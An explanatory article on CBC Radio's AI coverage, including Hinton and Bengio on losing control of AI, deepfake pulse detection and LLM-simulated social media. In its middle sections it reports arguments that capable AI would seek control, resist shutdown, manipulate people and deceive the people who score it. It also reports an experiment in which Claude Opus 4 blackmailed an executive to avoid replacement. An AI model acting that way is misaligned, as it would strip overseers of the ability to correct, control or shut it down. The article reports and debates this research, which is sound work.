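# AI risk and the future of AI on CBC Radio's Quirks & Quarks

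## The programme and its record on artificial intelligence

*Quirks & Quarks* is the weekly science programme of CBC Radio One, the English-language news and talk network of the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC). Diana Filer, a CBC producer, created it. Its podcast feed dates the first episode, hosted by David Suzuki, to 9 October 1975. Jay Ingram hosted from 1979 to 1991 and David Mowbray for four months in 1992. Bob McDonald has hosted it since then. The programme airs on Saturdays just after noon and lasts about 54 minutes. Its publicity gives a national audience of nearly 800,000 but also describes the programme as 40 years old, so the figure probably dates from about 2015. Some American public radio stations also carry it.

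The programme was covering artificial intelligence well before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the subject widely known. The computer scientist Doina Precup discussed recent advances in AI for the board game Go on the programme on 21 October 2017, according to McGill University's *Professor Precup on Quirks & Quarks* (2017). The discussion was probably prompted by a program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published that week, which learned Go by playing only against itself. By the spring of 2023, some of the field's best-known researchers were warning that people might lose control of AI. How much of that debate the programme could cover depended a good deal on how its producers fill each hour-long episode.

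A neural network is a program of many simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from data. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which can then converse and carry out tasks. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. People sometimes confuse loss of control with existential risk, but a loss of control could do serious harm that is still far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

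### How the format selects its subjects

CBC promises in its publicity that the programme will address the political, social, environmental and ethical implications of new science, which is broad enough to include any argument about AI. But most of the hour goes to short segments in which McDonald interviews a scientist about a paper that has just come out. A typical episode, from about 9 May 2025, had six segments. CBC linked each to a new study, five in journals and one on a preprint server, where scientists post papers before peer review. Six segments in 54 minutes leave about nine minutes each, enough to explain one result and how researchers got it.

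CBC's *Quirks and Quarks* also runs longer segments. Its 2024 listings include a documentary by the producer Sonya Buyting on ropeless fishing gear that could spare right whales from entanglement, several interviews with writers about their new books, and an hour on urban heat. Listeners send in questions for special shows; one listener from Moncton, New Brunswick, asked how close the Moon could come to the Earth and still stay in orbit. For its fiftieth anniversary, the programme held a panel before a live audience in Waterloo, Ontario, in October 2025. That December, CBC reran an hour-long show from 2000 that had imagined the science of 2025.

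CBC has offered the programme's audio online since 1993 and made it a podcast in 2005, the first of its major shows to become one. The audio archive on the programme's website goes back to September 2006. Older recordings occasionally resurface, as when the programme revisited a 2002 interview after the primatologist Jane Goodall died in October 2025. For most episodes, the most convenient record is CBC's written description, which usually names the guests and studies. Because it is not a transcript, it can confirm that a segment aired and which study it covered, but not what the guest argued.

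A new AI paper suits this format because it has a publication date and a finding small enough to cover in nine minutes. A general warning that AI may escape human control has neither, and one prominent warning aired elsewhere on CBC. On 8 May 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and a pioneer of neural networks, spoke about the danger on *Front Burner*, CBC's daily news podcast. The episode ran for 29 minutes and followed a news event, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, according to Metacast's directory page *AI ‘godfather’ on the tech’s global threat* (2023).

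Producers do make exceptions to the rule for other subjects. In October 2024, 44 researchers from 15 countries sent the Nordic Council of Ministers an open letter about the possible collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents. CBC covered the letter that week, together with a new ice-core study of what happened when the currents last collapsed. Around 24 May 2024, the virologist Ron Fouchier defended pandemic-preparedness experiments that make viruses more dangerous, in the same hour as a segment on a *Science* paper about self-spreading vaccines. The programme will therefore cover a warning, or a dispute over whether a line of research is worth its danger, especially if there is a new paper on the subject.

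Prizes can also lead to coverage. When Kerry Rowe of Queen's University won the Herzberg medal, which CBC calls Canada's most prestigious science prize, the programme of 8 November 2024 had a segment on Rowe's work on landfills, and it featured the next winner a year later. The episode of 11 October 2024 opened with Gary Ruvkun, co-winner of that week's Nobel Prize in medicine. CBC listed no segment on the physics prize, announced a day after the medicine prize, which went to John Hopfield and Hinton for work on neural networks. The lack of a news hook therefore cannot fully explain how the programme covers AI. Taste must also play a part, since a year of episode descriptions shows that much of the hour goes to animals, fossils and planets.

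### The segments, 2024 to 2025

The table lists segments from May 2024 to December 2025 whose CBC descriptions mentioned AI or machine learning (the training of programs on data), plus one on brains and computers. The dates are those of the podcast, which CBC normally releases on the Friday before the broadcast. Exact dates come from Metacast and CBC's episode list, *Explore every episode of the podcast Quirks and Quarks*; "about" marks dates inferred from the weekly order of episodes. The list may omit some segments because Metacast shows only the opening of each description for the winter of 2024–25. The table does not cover 2023 or the first months of 2024.

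| Date | Scientist or guest named by CBC | Study or project | Subject | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 17 May 2024 | None | Not named | Complexity in the calls of orangutans in Borneo | Research tool |
| About 17 May 2024 | Peter Newman and Morgan Crump, Penn State | Protected Areas Research Collaborative | Natural and human noise in US national parks | Research tool |
| 25 October 2024 | Douglas McCauley, University of California, Santa Barbara | *Marine Ecology Progress Series* | Forecasting sharks off a Californian beach | Research tool |
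| About 9 May 2025 | Peter Eisert, Humboldt University and Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute | *Frontiers in Imaging* | Deepfake videos that contain signs of a heartbeat | Hazard |
| About 9 May 2025 | Eran Elhaik, Lund University | *Genome Biology and Evolution* | Tracing bacteria to the city they came from | Research tool |
| About 26 September 2025 | Petter Törnberg, University of Amsterdam | Preprint | Why social media sites breed division | Research tool, in a study of a hazard |
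| About 26 September 2025 | Melanie Clapham, BearID Project; Tashina James-Matilpi, Tlowitsis First Nation | BearID Project | Recognising individual grizzlies | Research tool |
| 5 December 2025 | None | Not named | Using brains to build a better computer | Not stated |
| 12 December 2025 | Michael Wong, Carnegie Science | *PNAS* | Traces of life in ancient rocks | Research tool |

Based on their descriptions, none of the nine segments was about superintelligence, loss of control or existential risk. Two concern a more immediate hazard. Eisert's is about deepfakes, which are video, images or sound made or altered by AI to show something that did not happen. Törnberg's is about the structure of social media, with AI-generated participants in place of real users. A documentary on information overload from about 16 May 2025 also touches on manipulation, but CBC's description does not mention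 AI.

In the remaining segments, apart from the one on brains and computers, AI is a research tool, used mostly to process more recordings or pictures than people could. According to the spring 2024 notes of CBC's *Quirks and Quarks*, the Penn State team turned to machine learning to help log every natural and human noise in thousands of hours of sound from the US National Park Service. McCauley's group flew drones over Padaro Beach and combined the footage with AI to develop a forecast of when the water would be "sharky", in CBC's word. The group counted up to 15 sharks a day near unaware surfers, at a beach where sharks and people rarely come into conflict.

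In the grizzly project, scientists and guardians from five First Nations of the Nanwakolas Council want to track individual bears across the southern Great Bear Rainforest of British Columbia. They set out camera traps, and the BearID Project's software identifies the bear in each photo. CBC interviewed Clapham, who directs the project, and James-Matilpi, who coordinates the guardians' logistics.

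Elhaik's team trained an AI tool on nearly 4,500 samples of microbiomes, the communities of bacteria that live in a given place, from subway systems, soil and oceans around the world. The tool identified the correct city for 92 per cent of the urban samples. In Hong Kong, which had supplied a lot of the data, it identified the correct subway station with 82 per cent accuracy. The Hong Kong result probably owes much to dense sampling, and similar accuracy should not be expected in a city with only a handful of swabs. CBC headed the item with a warning to criminals, and the distinction between tool and hazard is less clear here than the table suggests. Software that can place an object in a city by its bacteria can help a detective, but it could equally help someone with worse reasons for tracking people.

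Signs of the earliest life on Earth are very hard to detect. An international team that included Wong, an astrobiologist, built an AI tool to look for faint chemical remains of life in ancient rocks, and used it to find new evidence of life in rocks 3.3 billion years old. According to CBC, scientists could also use the tool to look for signs of past life in material from Mars.

The programme also covered the limits of machines. In the episode of about 17 May 2024, Max Donelan of Simon Fraser University presented a comparison of animals with the newest agile robots. The robots were stronger and faster, but the animals still performed better overall because their bodies work better as integrated systems and respond more quickly to changing conditions.

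CBC's episode descriptions stop mentioning AI after December 2025, and none of the 23 summaries from 2 January to 5 June 2026 refers to it. Some of the studies covered that spring may well have used machine learning, but most items by then got a single line, which would have described the grizzly segment only as a story about bears. The omission is stronger evidence that no segment treated AI as a danger, since such a segment would have been harder to summarise without mentioning AI, though one of the 23 summaries covers only the lead item.

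### Brains and computers

The segment of 5 December 2025 is the hardest in the table to place. CBC said only that scientists are using our brains to build a better computer, and named neither a guest nor a study. Two quite different lines of research fit that description. Some engineers copy features of the brain in chips or software, partly because the brain uses so little energy. Other researchers grow living human neurons in a dish and connect them to electronics. The segment could have covered either of these, or something else.

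Artificial neural networks are named after the brain but resemble it only slightly. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Brains contain many types of neuron in a tangle of connections, and artificial networks lack both the variety and the tangle. Computational neuroscientists do not regard this as a failure. They think that borrowing strategies from biology could make artificial networks more efficient, and that the networks could serve as models for studying the brain.

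Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, told Quanta Magazine that AI researchers are discovering new routes to intelligence, not re-creating human biology. If he is right, experience with human minds is an unreliable guide to what an AI system will be able to do and how it will use those abilities.

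## Losing control of AI: Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on CBC Radio

*Quirks & Quarks* covered the fear of losing control of AI at least once, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio won the Herzberg medal on 1 November, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio awarded the Gerhard Herzberg Canada Gold Medal* (2023). The prize prompted McDonald to interview him for that week's programme. CBC wrote in its episode description that the winner "cautions world about his work". CBC also published an edited extract from the conversation, which a blog reposted under the title *the future of artificial intelligence(AI)* (2023).

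Bengio first described the work that had earned the medal. In 2000 he published a paper on neural networks that model sequences of words, using a method very close to the one behind today's chatbots. In 2014 he helped introduce attention, which weights each word in a passage so that the network can draw mainly on the few that matter for the next step. Attention first improved machine translation and later language models.

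Bengio first worried about AI about a decade before the interview, when large companies started using neural networks to target advertisements. He thought they might end up manipulating people. ChatGPT raised his concern "by a whole notch". He told McDonald that machines might eventually surpass people at everything, and that along the way they could become dangerous in the wrong hands or escape human control.

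McDonald asked Bengio why he had not seen this coming. "I should have," Bengio replied. He said that human-level AI had seemed decades or even centuries away, and that researchers find it hard to think of their own work as a danger to society. If he is right about that difficulty, the calm of many AI researchers is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, although this is not itself a reason to expect disaster.

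Bengio wanted governments to register potentially dangerous systems, check that their developers take precautions, and harmonise their laws. He also wanted journalists, academics and civil society to have oversight alongside regulators, because powerful AI could concentrate power in a few hands. He praised a bill that Canada was preparing, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued in January 2025. The extract ends with a hopeful example from biology, where AI could help scientists design drugs by finding patterns in cell data that no human brain can take in.

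No later *Quirks & Quarks* interview with Bengio about AI risk has turned up, and none at all with Geoffrey Hinton. An interview with Hinton was most likely in October 2024, when he won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The lack of a segment on his prize may mean little, because in October 2023 the programme covered the medicine and chemistry prizes, and CBC listed nothing on physics that year either. The autumn 2025 Herzberg medallist was David Wishart, whom NSERC (2025), the council that awards the medal, calls a pioneer in metabolomics, the study of the small molecules in living things.

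### Interviews on other CBC programmes

Both men spoke about AI risk at greater length elsewhere on CBC. Hinton talked to Nil Köksal on *As It Happens*, an evening interview programme, almost certainly on Wednesday 3 May 2023, the week news broke that he had left Google. He called it conceivable that advanced intelligence "could just take over from us", which "would mean the end of people", as Goodyear reported in *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"*. Bengio's *Front Burner* interview followed on 8 May. He was then calling for a pause in developing systems like GPT-4, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, and the episode covered near-term dangers and what it would take for AI to threaten humanity, according to Metacast.

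On 5 September 2024 Bengio appeared on *The Current*, CBC Radio's weekday current-affairs programme. According to the publicity for The Current's *Does Yoshua Bengio regret helping to create AI?* (2024), he wishes he had included an off switch. After the Nobel announcement on 8 October, Hinton also spoke to CBC's Toronto morning show, in an episode listed as This is Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton thought the call from Sweden might be a scam* (2024). Its description mentions only the prize, so it is unclear whether he repeated his warnings there.

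Hinton and Bengio share an argument, made in more detail outside CBC, that has three premises: digital systems may become more intelligent than people, systems with goals will tend to seek control and avoid shutdown, and nobody yet knows how to make those goals safe. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Their opponents were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. LeCun and Mitchell disputed all three premises.

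### Machines more intelligent than people

"In a few years time they may be significantly more intelligent than people," Hinton told Köksal, as quoted in *Canadian artificial intelligence leader Geoffrey Hinton piles on fears of computer takeover*. For most of his career, he had not expected this to happen in his lifetime. He changed his mind partly because of an advantage digital systems have over brains, which he also discusses in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*.

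The advantage comes from copying. Everything a neural network has learned is in its connection strengths, which are numbers. Engineers can therefore run many identical copies of a network, give each one different data, and then combine the changes so that every copy gains what the others learned. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring. A physicist has to put what she knows into words, and her students need years to absorb it. Hinton's point does not depend on artificial networks resembling the brain, and is stronger if they do not.

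He also thinks that these networks understand and reason much as people do, a view that Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* explains in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. Mitchell has long been sceptical of such claims. She argues that people readily credit a fluent machine with understanding, and that a high score on a test designed for humans may be weak evidence of understanding in a system that has read millions of similar questions. LeCun's objection was narrower. He expected machines to surpass people eventually, but not through language models, which he thought had little grasp of the physical world and could not really plan.

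Neither objection weakens the premise much today. The systems of 2026 plan and reason far better than those LeCun was describing, however well or badly they grasp the physical world. Mitchell's question about understanding remains interesting, but a system could outmanoeuvre people without understanding anything the way people do, just as chess programs beat grandmasters long before anyone thought they understood chess.

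### Control as a means to other ends

Hinton says a very intelligent machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake. "There's a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control," he says in Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*. Suppose a company tells an AI system to finish a long scientific calculation. More computers would help, and so would more money to rent them. A shutdown would end the calculation, so a system that plans well has a reason to prevent one, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

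Hinton expects a rogue AI to learn to manipulate people into leaving it on, according to Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*. If so, an off switch of the kind Bengio wishes he had included would work only if the person in charge of it resisted that manipulation.

Bengio gives more weight to the way developers train AI. He told Maclean's that the only known method is to teach systems to maximise rewards. A reward is a score that goes up when the system does what its trainers like. But a system can also raise its score without doing what its trainers want. It might learn to deceive the people who score it, and a sufficiently capable system might take control of the scoring. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking back that control.

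LeCun rejects this argument. He thinks intelligence alone does not produce a wish to dominate, which evolved in some social animals because it helped them reproduce. Orangutans, for example, are intelligent but largely solitary, and show little interest in dominating others. In his view, engineers would have to build the drive into AI, and they have no reason to do so. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines AI as an ambitious human, but it largely misses Hinton's argument that control is useful for almost any task. LeCun would need to show that capable systems can pursue long tasks without treating human interference as an obstacle. Perhaps they can, since people often work hard for an employer without trying to take over the firm, though conscience and the law also restrain people.

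Experiments have since provided some evidence on this dispute. Bengio told the World Economic Forum's podcast that AI systems now have goals "that we did not put in", some of which go against their instructions. In one experiment in *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave language models control of email at a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a system will resist shutdown only if engineers give it a drive to survive.

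### The problem of safe goals

Hinton says the research question is how to prevent AI systems "from ever wanting to take control", and that "nobody knows the answer". He and Bengio both explain the worry by comparing AI to a tiger cub. Bengio says training an AI is like raising a cub because you cannot tell what sort of adult you will get. Hinton says you should worry about the cub unless you can be very sure that it won't want to kill you when it grows up.

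Mitchell thinks the usual disaster stories contradict themselves. In one, people ask a superintelligent machine to stop climate change, and it does so by getting rid of the people. She objects that a machine that clever would surely understand that this was not what they meant. But a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a con artist may understand a victim's wishes perfectly and use that knowledge against them. Training would have to make the machine do what it understands people to want, and reward-based training cannot guarantee that. Mitchell also argues that values and intelligence develop together, and that a mind with superhuman abilities and a crude fixed goal may not be possible. This argument is harder to dismiss, though a goal need not be crude to be bad for people.

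LeCun treats AI safety as ordinary engineering. Nobody proved that jet engines were safe before building one; engineers made them reliable over decades of testing and repair. He expects AI to become safe the same way, with built-in objectives that act as guardrails. The comparison is weakest for the most serious failures, because investigators can study a crashed aircraft and correct the next design, but people who lost control of a superintelligent system might not get a second chance. Engineers also design an engine part by part, whereas a neural network emerges from training and its makers only partly understand how it works.

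Hinton thinks competition makes the problem worse. On the day of his *As It Happens* interview, he said at EmTech Digital, a technology conference, that rivalry between companies and between countries left no obvious way to stop the race. "It's not clear there is a solution," he said. Another Canadian, Joelle Pineau of McGill University and Meta, spoke enthusiastically at the same conference about open-source AI, which lets developers share their discoveries freely.

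About two-thirds of the Munk audience supported the motion before the debate. LeCun and Mitchell won over a few per cent, enough to win under the rules, but most of the audience still thought AI was an existential threat. That seems a reasonable verdict on the arguments if "threat" means a serious possibility, though the premises don't establish how likely it is. Hinton has put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent, but Fortune reported that he called this a "wild guess" in an interview. He was more confident that the figure is between 1 and 99 per cent.

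### Where Hinton and Bengio differ

"I'm just sounding the alarm," Hinton says in the University of Toronto interview, which is a fair description of his role. He warned in his Nobel banquet speech in December 2024 that companies "motivated by short-term profits" will not put safety first, according to The Logic. He has been much less specific about remedies. In August 2025 he suggested that developers should try to give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, so that it would care about people even once it was more powerful than they were, but he did not explain how to do it.

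Bengio warns of political dangers as well as loss of control. In an interview for WNYC Studios, he said that AI could disrupt democracies in the short term and that loss of control might come later, with more capable systems. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, to develop a technical remedy he calls Scientist AI. According to RBC, LawZero describes it as non-agentic, meaning that it is supposed to understand and evaluate things without pursuing goals of its own.

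An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, and further training rewards it for answers that people like. Both steps can train it to produce false statements. Scientist AI would instead estimate how likely a statement is to be true. During training, it would treat a sentence in a document as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would have to infer whether the writer was right, mistaken or lying. Bengio calls the result honest because nothing in the training should reward it for pleasing or persuading anyone.

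Such a system could be used to make a more dangerous AI agent safer. Before the agent took an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate was too high. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on global risks, Bengio also suggested that agents based on this approach might be more capable than present ones. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, called the proposal "huge if true" and noted that not everyone accepts it.

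There are good reasons to doubt this approach. Companies want agents that can do work, and a firm that relied on a cautious adviser might lose business to one that did not. The guard would also have to foresee the consequences of plans made by a system that might be cleverer than it is. And a very good predictor could easily be turned into an agent, since anyone could ask it which action would best achieve some aim and then take that action. So Scientist AI would still need the laws and oversight that Bengio described to McDonald in 2023. Bengio nevertheless told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because of this research.

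## Deepfakes, information overload and social media

Bengio's first worry about AI was that companies would use it to manipulate people. Three *Quirks & Quarks* segments in 2025 covered dangers closer to manipulation than to loss of control. CBC released an interview about deepfakes on 9 May, a documentary about information overload on 16 May, and an interview about social media on 26 September. CBC named the September episode after its item on grizzlies.

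### Reading a pulse from a face

The guest on 9 May was Peter Eisert, who works on computer graphics and vision in Berlin. He discussed a method of spotting deepfakes that relies on the heartbeat. Each beat pushes a little more blood into the vessels under the skin. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so the face changes colour very slightly. Viewers don't notice the change, but a camera records it, and software can bring it out by averaging the colour of a large area of skin. Doctors use the same effect in the pulse oximeter, a sensor that usually clips onto a finger. The version that works at a distance is called remote photoplethysmography.

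Developers of deepfake software want faces that look right, so they had no reason to reproduce a colour change that viewers cannot see. Researchers assumed that the signal would be lost when a neural network redrew the face, so a video without a pulse was probably a fake. Detectors based on this idea did very well in tests. Detectors are usually scored by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. DeepFakesON-Phys, a pulse-based detector from 2020, scored 0.999 on a collection of celebrity face swaps, according to *PulseGuard* (2026).

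### Deepfakes with a heartbeat

Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues (2025) noted in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, the study behind the interview, that much of this research relied on poor-quality video. Eisert's group therefore filmed its own videos of twelve people talking and reading in a studio, and fitted some of them with sensors that recorded their true pulse.

They then trained a neural network for each pair of people. One part of the network compresses a picture of either face, and two other parts rebuild the picture, each as a different member of the pair. To make a deepfake, the researchers feed in film of the first person, which they call the driver video, and rebuild it as the second. This puts the second person's face on the first person's performance. They made 858 deepfakes this way and 32 more with DeepFaceLive, an open-source program that swaps faces in real time.

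To find a pulse, their software tracks the face with a mesh of 918 triangles and warps every frame to a standard position, so that a nod does not look like a change of colour. It averages the colour over the face and finds the strongest rhythm between 42 and 180 beats per minute. It needs at least ten seconds of video, and estimates from five-second stretches were about three times as scattered. The software also looks for rhythms in two patches of background and subtracts them. In one driver video, the background flickered about 150 times per minute, while the person's pulse was 59 beats per minute. The flicker and the pulse were about equally strong in the deepfake, so without the subtraction the software could have reported the flicker as the pulse.

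On the genuine videos, the estimates were off by 1.8 beats per minute on average. A deepfake has no pulse of its own, so the researchers compared its apparent pulse with that of the person in the driver video. The average error was 1.85 beats per minute for the deepfakes from their own network and 3.24 for those from DeepFaceLive. People at rest usually have heart rates between 60 and 90, so the match is much closer than chance would give. The pulse was fainter in the deepfakes than in the originals, but it was detectable even though nobody had tried to put it in.

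The heartbeat in a deepfake evidently comes from the driver video. Eisert told the journal's publisher that small variations in skin tone "get transferred to the deepfake together with facial motion" (Dijkstra, 2025, *Deepfakes now come with a realistic heartbeat, making them harder to unmask*). A swapped face has to match the light and colour of each frame or it would look pasted on, so the flush of each heartbeat is probably copied too. Results were less consistent for older deepfakes. In FaceForensics++, a collection from 2019, the correlation between the heart rate in a fake and in its driver ranged from −0.23 to 0.91.

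CBC wrote that "artificially generated videos" used to lack signs of a heart rate but no longer do. That claim is broader than the evidence, because the deepfakes Eisert's group made were all face swaps, which start from film of a living person. Other methods animate a single photograph, which has no pulse to carry over into the video.

Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026), in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, compared two deepfake methods on videos of 81 people who had worn pulse sensors. Heart-rate estimates were off by 3.1 beats per minute for the genuine videos, 5.7 for face swaps, and 12.5 for videos in which software made a face copy someone else's movements. A distorted pulse may still expose some fakes. Yang and colleagues also built a detector that combines the pulse with movements of the head, eyes and facial muscles. It reached an AUC of 0.93 on the face swaps and 0.97 on the copied movements.

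Pulse detectors may never have detected a pulse. *Pulse or Provenance?* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026) studied fakes that animate a still picture to match a voice. A crude measure of colour change separated these from genuine videos with an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.87 for a dedicated pulse reader. The crude measure worked just as well on the background, where there is no pulse. When the researchers added an artificial pulse to the fakes, the detector still caught nearly all of them. It was relying on faint flickers between frames, which appear when software animates a still face.

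When Harraq and Aldwairi tested detectors of this kind on a second collection of videos, the detectors labelled more than 99 per cent of the genuine ones as fake. An earlier result had hinted at the problem. As Seibold and colleagues mention, the developers of FakeCatcher, one of the first pulse-based detectors, reported in 2020 that rhythms too fast for a human heart separated real videos from fake ones better than rhythms in the heart-rate range did.

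Eisert's group now proposes to look at how blood moves within the face. A pulse reaches different patches of skin at different moments, and the deepfakes in the group's experiments did not reproduce these differences realistically. A neural network trained on maps of local blood flow scored an AUC of 0.874 in a preliminary test. The result is promising, but somebody should repeat Harraq and Aldwairi's checks on this network, because it too may have learned something other than blood flow. The group admits that forgers could also learn to imitate the pattern. Fraunhofer HHI (2025), Eisert's institute, suggests cryptographic marks to show that a video is authentic. These would not depend on keeping ahead of forgers, but they cannot help with the many genuine videos that have no mark.

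### Searching for what you already believe

People can be misinformed without seeing a fake. Producer Amanda Buckiewicz's documentary of 16 May was about how badly people cope with large amounts of information, which CBC said makes them vulnerable to "bias, misinformation and manipulation". The guests were Friedrich Götz and Vasileia Karasavva, psychologists at the University of British Columbia; Timothy Caulfield, a professor of law and public health at the University of Alberta; Eugina Leung, who teaches marketing at Tulane University; and Jonathan Kimmelman, a medical ethicist at McGill. CBC did not name their studies, and only Leung's is easy to identify. Leung and Oleg Urminsky of the University of Chicago had published a paper on internet search less than eight weeks earlier.

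*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, 14 of them preregistered, with their plans recorded in advance. The studies found that people tend to choose search terms that fit what they already think. For example, one participant looking up the health effects of caffeine searched for "caffeine negative effects", while others searched for "benefits of caffeine". The search engine then returns pages that match those terms, so the searcher sees little that might change their mind. According to Scientific American, generally fewer than 10 per cent of participants chose such terms knowingly.

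PsyPost reported in *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble* that the researchers tested Google, Bing and ChatGPT, along with search engines and chatbots they built themselves. Chatbots are open to the same problem as search engines because they also answer the question they get. Leung and Urminsky found that broader results made people more willing to revise their beliefs, and a chatbot could easily mention the benefits of caffeine to someone who asks about the harms. But whoever decides how broad the answers are has some influence over what millions of people believe, and most users would probably never notice.

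### A social network of language models

Petter Törnberg, the guest on 26 September, studies what happens when people get their information from one another. He and Maik Larooij, a colleague at the University of Amsterdam, wanted to know whether a different design would make social media less divisive. This is hard to test on a real platform because companies have restricted researchers' access to their data, and nobody outside a company can rerun its network with a different feed.

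Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, therefore built a small network of their own and used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to make the users' decisions. This approach is called generative social simulation. They based the users on 500 profiles from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Each profile included details such as age, income, religion and party, and a language model added a job and hobbies.

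At each step, the program picked a random user, who could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another user. A user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts it followed and five popular ones from accounts it did not. The researchers ran the simulation five times, for 10,000 steps each.

The users soon sorted themselves into political camps, and on average about 92 per cent of follower links joined users from the same group. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90 per cent of the reposts. More partisan users tended to have slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and in one of the five runs it was 0.01. The simulation is therefore much better evidence for echo chambers and concentrated influence than for the amplification of extremes.

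Larooij and Törnberg think reposting drives all three. Users repost what provokes a reaction. A repost shows the author to new people, some of whom become followers, so the author's next post starts with a larger audience. Emotional and partisan reactions thus determine who becomes visible and what everybody sees later.

They then tried six changes that other researchers had suggested, each in a more extreme form than a real company would likely accept. The follower counts in the table are averages over five runs.

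| Change | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Newest posts from strangers, not the most popular | Followers of the most popular user down from 203 to 56; extreme users gained more influence |
| Less weight for dominant voices | Preference for posts with few reposts | Followers of the most popular user down to 132; no measurable effect on echo chambers or extremes |
| More from the other party | Preference for posts by political opponents | Little change |
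| Bridging | Preference for posts with high scores for empathy and reasoning | Links within groups down from 92 to 87 per cent; extreme users lost influence; attention slightly more concentrated |
| Hidden statistics | No follower or repost counts | More following and reposting, but much the same network |
| Hidden biographies | No profiles when choosing whom to follow | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg's simulation supports only part of their conclusion that the problems can arise without any recommendation algorithm and may be part of the basic design of social media. Half of each user's original feed consisted of posts chosen for their popularity, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. The chronological feed is a better test because it removed that preference. It made attention much less concentrated, so the algorithm was responsible for a good deal of the inequality. But the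 echo chambers remained and the advantage of extreme users grew, which supports the conclusion on those two points, at least for simulated users.

### From simulated users to real ones

A language model playing a Republican from Ohio may behave the way people describe Republicans, which is not necessarily how Republicans behave. These models were also trained on a great deal of text about echo chambers, and might produce them partly for that reason. Simulated users also do not get bored or leave for another platform, whereas chronological feeds often make real people use a platform less.

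Larooij and Törnberg accept much of this criticism. They say such simulations are even harder to match to real data than older ones, in which users follow simple rules. They call their findings a "starting-point for further inquiry". In their defence, they say they were looking for general patterns, not exact human behaviour. They also repeated the basic simulation with models from Meta and DeepSeek and saw the same patterns. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three models were trained on similar text and may share the same stereotypes.

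Comparing simulations with studies of people is more useful. Showing users more posts from the other party did little in the simulation, and studies of people have also found that exposure to opposing views is not enough to bring the sides together. A newer simulation allows a more direct comparison. For *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a team that included Meta researchers showed real Twitter posts to 13,835 simulated users and tested three ways of getting them to engage with verified news. Moving news to the top of the feed worked best. The team could compare another method, adding more news to the feed, with a similar experiment on people. The effect was in the same direction and of similar size for the amount of news added.

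This is encouraging, but it concerns quick reactions to a feed. Larooij and Törnberg's argument is about how a network grows over thousands of interactions, during which small errors in each user's behaviour could add up. Their account of reposting is a plausible hypothesis about real platforms, but the table is a much poorer guide to what would happen if a company adopted one of the six changes.

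## Predictions about the future, made in 2000 and 2025

*Quirks & Quarks* marked its 25th anniversary in 2000 by imagining the science of 2025, and its 50th in 2025 by asking a panel about the next half-century. No transcript of the 2000 show has turned up, nor has a list of the scientists who took part. Anyone who wants to check their predictions about computers and robots will have to listen to the recording, which CBC released again on 25 December 2025.

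In CBC's description, a robot named Zargon wakes a clone of Bob McDonald in 2025 to hear scientists discuss the intervening years. The premise was presumably a joke and not a forecast, but half of it proved fairly accurate. By the end of 2025, anyone with a phone could ask a language model aloud what had happened in science since 2000 and get a decent spoken answer, with some mistakes. In 2000, when Bengio published his early paper on neural networks that model sequences of words, a system that could hold that conversation would have seemed much harder to build than a machine that could shake someone awake.

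The prediction about the clone was less accurate. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but by 2025 there was no credible evidence that anyone had cloned a person. Even if someone had started cloning McDonald during the broadcast, the clone would have been about 24 in 2025 and would have had no memory of the programme.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast is checkable if people who disagree about it today can later agree on whether it came true. This requires a defined event and a date. "Machines will one day be more intelligent than people" can never be proved wrong because it has no date, so a believer can always say that the day has not come yet. Adding a date helps only if people also agree on what counts as more intelligent.

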